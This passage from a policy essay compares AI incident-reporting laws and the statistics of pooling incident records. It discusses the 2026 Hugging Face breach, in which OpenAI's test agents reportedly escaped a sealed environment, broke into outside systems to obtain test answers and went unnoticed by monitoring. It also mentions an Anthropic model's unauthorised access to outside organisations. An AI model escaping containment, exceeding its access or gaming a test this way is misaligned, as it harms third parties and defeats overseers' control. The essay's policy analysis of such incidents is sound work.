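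New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same four definitions. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, the shortest of which is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

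| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate rule |
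| Who else may see it | The legislature, the governor, federal and state agencies | Other government bodies | Confidentiality rules apply |

None of these laws gives other developers access to the reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests, and under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. The reports also contain little detail. The two states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

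Other developers will probably learn most from the annual summaries. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. New York's equivalent starts a year later and may also cover anything else the office there considers relevant to safety, which could include lessons from incidents.

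A filter could do little with such a summary. Aggregation removes the details of each case, so a recipient can't tell which incidents happened in systems like its own. California's law doesn't require developers to report how many deployments they ran, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. The summary may also fail to keep companies anonymous, because few of them train models this large. If the summary for a year with few incidents includes one that newspapers have already covered, readers will know which company it involved.

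### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI had run its hacking test in a sealed environment without internet access. The agents escaped to the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena checked the event against the state definitions. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The fourth requires that the agents deceived OpenAI, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents might have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. The increase in catastrophic risk is even harder to establish than the deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was arguably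 not reportable, and California officials later said that it did not meet the threshold.

They also object that, under the law, a developer must work out whether the model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help people answer such questions.

OpenAI notified the EU of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives one reason for doubt. The duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal one it never released.

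Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered the OpenAI breach and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. If a regulator with legal powers had trouble getting enough detail, a voluntary pool of competitors would probably have more trouble.

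### Near misses and the case against broad mandates

OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). A report then might have led OpenAI to strengthen its test environment and other developers to check theirs. But a reporting rule would have helped only if somebody had noticed the probing at the time.

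In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI proposed a set of changes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Several would directly affect the quality of a pool:

| Proposal | What it would add to a pool |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | More records |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Events like the Hugging Face breach |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Details on which to compare cases |
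| Identify more reliably which agent did what | Records attached to the right system |
| Investigate serious cases independently | Causes, established by someone other than the developer |
| Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly | Less reason to hide an event |
| Make developers fix failures, and share the lessons across the industry | A route to other developers |

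Four months earlier, in a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum had argued against the first of these. It accepted that near misses can matter for safety but said voluntary channels are generally better suited to them. It argued that an overly broad mandate would discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily and produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. It also argued that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the results.

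What happened to OpenAI gives some support to the point about discouragement, since lawyers at other companies have presumably noticed it. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the breach and then served a subpoena, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

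The point about comparability is a weaker argument for voluntary sharing. Companies that choose what to share will differ at least as much as companies that interpret a vague law. A precise law would remove some of the difference, and the planned standards authority might too.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining the two approaches, drawing on other sectors' systems. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and burdensome disclosures only for a narrow range. That seems a reasonable answer to the Forum, provided the brief reports don't expose a company to the same legal risk as the detailed ones.

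### What rarity does to a predictor

Suppose developers solve these problems and pool records of both good and bad deployments. One of them then trains a predictor to estimate which planned deployments will go wrong. The predictor's usefulness depends heavily on how often deployments go wrong.

Let *b* be the share of deployments that go bad, *r* the predictor's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. Out of *N* deployments, *b* × *N* go bad, and the predictor flags *r* × *b* × *N* of them. The other (1 − *b*) × *N* go well, and it wrongly flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

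precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 100,000 deployments and a predictor with a recall of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.25, which would be respectable in the defect literature:

| Share that go bad | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |

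The predictor distinguishes bad deployments from good ones equally well in every row. A flag always triples the odds of trouble (0.75 ÷ 0.25), but when problems are rare, the tripled odds are still low. If one deployment in a thousand had a problem, staff would review 334 flagged deployments for each problem they found, and the predictor would still miss a quarter of the problems.

To bring precision back to 25% at that rate without losing recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, from 25% to about 0.23%. Local filtering roughly halved the median false alarm rate on the NASA projects. A developer could use a stricter cutoff instead, but would miss more real problems.

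A company could afford 25,000 unnecessary automated reviews of agents' permissions, but it couldn't afford to delay 25,000 customers.

A predictor of near misses would have higher precision than a predictor of harm because near misses are more common. If one deployment in 100 has a near miss, precision rises to 2.9%, and the algorithm has ten times as many bad cases to learn from. But how many near misses turn into harm depends on each company's safeguards.

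### The price of filtering

A pool might still help developers estimate how often incidents happen. Rarity creates a different problem here, because the usual record is a long run of deployments without an incident.

Such a run does set a limit on the true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no incidents in *n* independent deployments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

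upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*

Suppose that six developers have each run 1,000 deployments without an incident, and a seventh is about to release its first agent. It can use all their records or only those of the developers it most resembles:

| Records used | Deployments | Upper limit on the incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| The two most similar | 2,000 | 0.15% |
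| All six | 6,000 | 0.05% |

Filtering out four developers makes the limit three times as high. Defect researchers could discard most of a donor's modules and still have hundreds left, many of them defective. Estimates from incident records are already imprecise, and each discarded record makes them less precise.

The lower limits from pooling hold only if the developers' true rates are alike. Suppose five of the six have a rate close to zero and the sixth has a rate of 0.15%. The sixth has a 22% chance of completing 1,000 deployments without an incident. If it does, the pool gives an upper limit of 0.05% for everyone, a third of the sixth developer's true rate.

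Six clean records limit only the average rate unless we assume the companies are similar. An average of 0.05% across six developers could mean a rate of 0.3% at one and zero at the others, and that developer could have calculated the 0.3% limit from its own 1,000 deployments. So the improvement from 0.3% to 0.05% comes entirely from assuming that the companies are alike. The improvement to the filtered limit of 0.15% also comes entirely from this assumption, though it is easier to believe for two similar companies than for six.

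Incident records can hardly show whether two developers have similar underlying risk. A developer with an incident rate of 0.03% per deployment has a 74% chance of a clean record over 1,000 deployments, and one with five times that rate still has a 22% chance. A clean record is therefore only about three times as likely to come from the safer developer. The seventh company would have to judge similarity from inputs, such as the agents' permissions and tools, and a filter on inputs can't detect a difference in underlying risk.

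### How banks pool their losses

Banks have worked on a similar problem for longer. They suffer "operational losses" from fraud, failed computer systems and staff mistakes, and the worst losses are too rare for any one bank to estimate from its own history. Since 2002, members of the ORX association have exchanged anonymised records of losses of €20,000 or more. The Basel II banking rules of 2004 let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses, provided the models also used relevant outside data.

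The rules provided for adjusting that data. Records were supposed to include the causes of each loss and the size of the business where it occurred, so that another bank could judge whether the loss was relevant. That bank could then drop losses from activities it didn't engage in and scale the rest to its own size. If, to take an invented example, losses grew with the fourth root of a bank's revenue, a €10 million loss at a bank with ten times the revenue would count as 10 ÷ 10^0.25, or about €5.6 million.

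Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa (2000) found that larger firms had larger losses, but that size accounted for only about 5% of the variation, so scaling losses by size would adjust for little of it. The rest presumably depended on factors such as the type of business and the quality of a bank's controls. Controls are hard to describe in a shared record, and AI developers' safeguards would be too.

Filtering also gave banks an incentive to dismiss a rival's enormous loss as irrelevant, since doing so could lower their own capital requirements. An AI developer likewise has an interest in deciding that the Hugging Face breach has no bearing on its own, better-protected test environment, though it might be right.

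In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets these rules, decided to withdraw the banks' own models. It said they were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much for their results to be comparable. The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's income and, in most versions, its own past losses, with no outside records. The Committee objected to the models as a whole, so its decision doesn't show that pooling was useless. Banks still exchange records through ORX, partly to compare themselves with others and to imagine what could go wrong. But the decision is discouraging for anyone who hopes to calculate precise risks from pooled incidents, because banks had many more records than AI developers have, a shared set of loss categories, and supervisors who required them to record their losses.

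### Unequal detection and reporting

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. An incident gets into a pool only if the company detects it and then reports it, so the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share detected and by the share of those reported. Two invented companies each run 100,000 deployments:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 500 |
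| Share detected | 90% | 40% |
| Share of those reported | 90% | 50% |
| Incidents in the pool | 162 | 100 |

Company B has two and a half times as many incidents but looks safer, because 400 of its 500 bad deployments would be in the pool as clean cases. A recipient that resembles B and filters for similar donors would estimate an incident rate one-fifth of the true one.

Detection rates can also vary within a company, which misleads a predictor about what causes incidents. Suppose that customer-facing and internal agents both cause incidents in 0.5% of deployments, but the company detects 80% of the customer-facing incidents and only 10% of the internal ones. The recorded rates would be 0.4% and 0.05%. A predictor trained on these records would rate internal deployments as eight times safer, although only the detection rates differ. Incidents can start internally, as the Hugging Face breach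 did during a test.

Real monitoring misses serious events. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and that outside researchers discovered this after all the monitoring in place had missed it. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. An event with an outside victim is therefore more likely to become known than one that stays inside the developer.

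Poor detection also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. If a developer would notice only half of its incidents, 1,000 deployments without a recorded incident give an upper limit of about 0.6% on the incident rate, twice the earlier figure.

Developers could partly correct for this by measuring their detection rates. They could stage harmless incidents and count how many their monitors catch, or run two independent monitors and compare the results. If the first monitor detects 40 incidents, the second detects 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the second has caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. Its 30 incidents are then probably about 30% of the total, which suggests 100 altogether. This estimate will be too low if both monitors tend to miss the same kinds of incident. Neither method measures how many detected incidents a company decides not to report.

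### What one record can teach

Biased reporting does much less damage when developers use a record as a warning. A company can learn from one test environment's failure without knowing how many others stayed secure. After the Hugging Face breach, any developer could ask whether its own agents could reach the internet by a similar route, whether its test answers were stored somewhere the agents could break into, and how soon its staff would notice.

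Filtering could help with this too, as a simple search. A developer that uses a particular program to isolate its agents could look up every incident involving that program. It wouldn't need ten nearest neighbours, because one exact match might be enough to start an inspection. Incidents in unfamiliar types of system can also be useful, because they may reveal failures the company hasn't thought of, but a similarity filter would hide them.

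For this purpose, the details in the records matter far more than the number of records. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know about the breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the intrusion and how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. California does not directly ask for any of this in its four-part form. GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

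Disguising such a record is harder than disguising a table of module measurements. A predictor can still work if a line count is off by a fifth, but a security team can't look for a flaw in a program that the record doesn't name. The team often doesn't need the AI developer's name, so the Forum's existing channel could carry reports that omit it and describe the failure in full, once the maker of the flawed software has had time to repair it.
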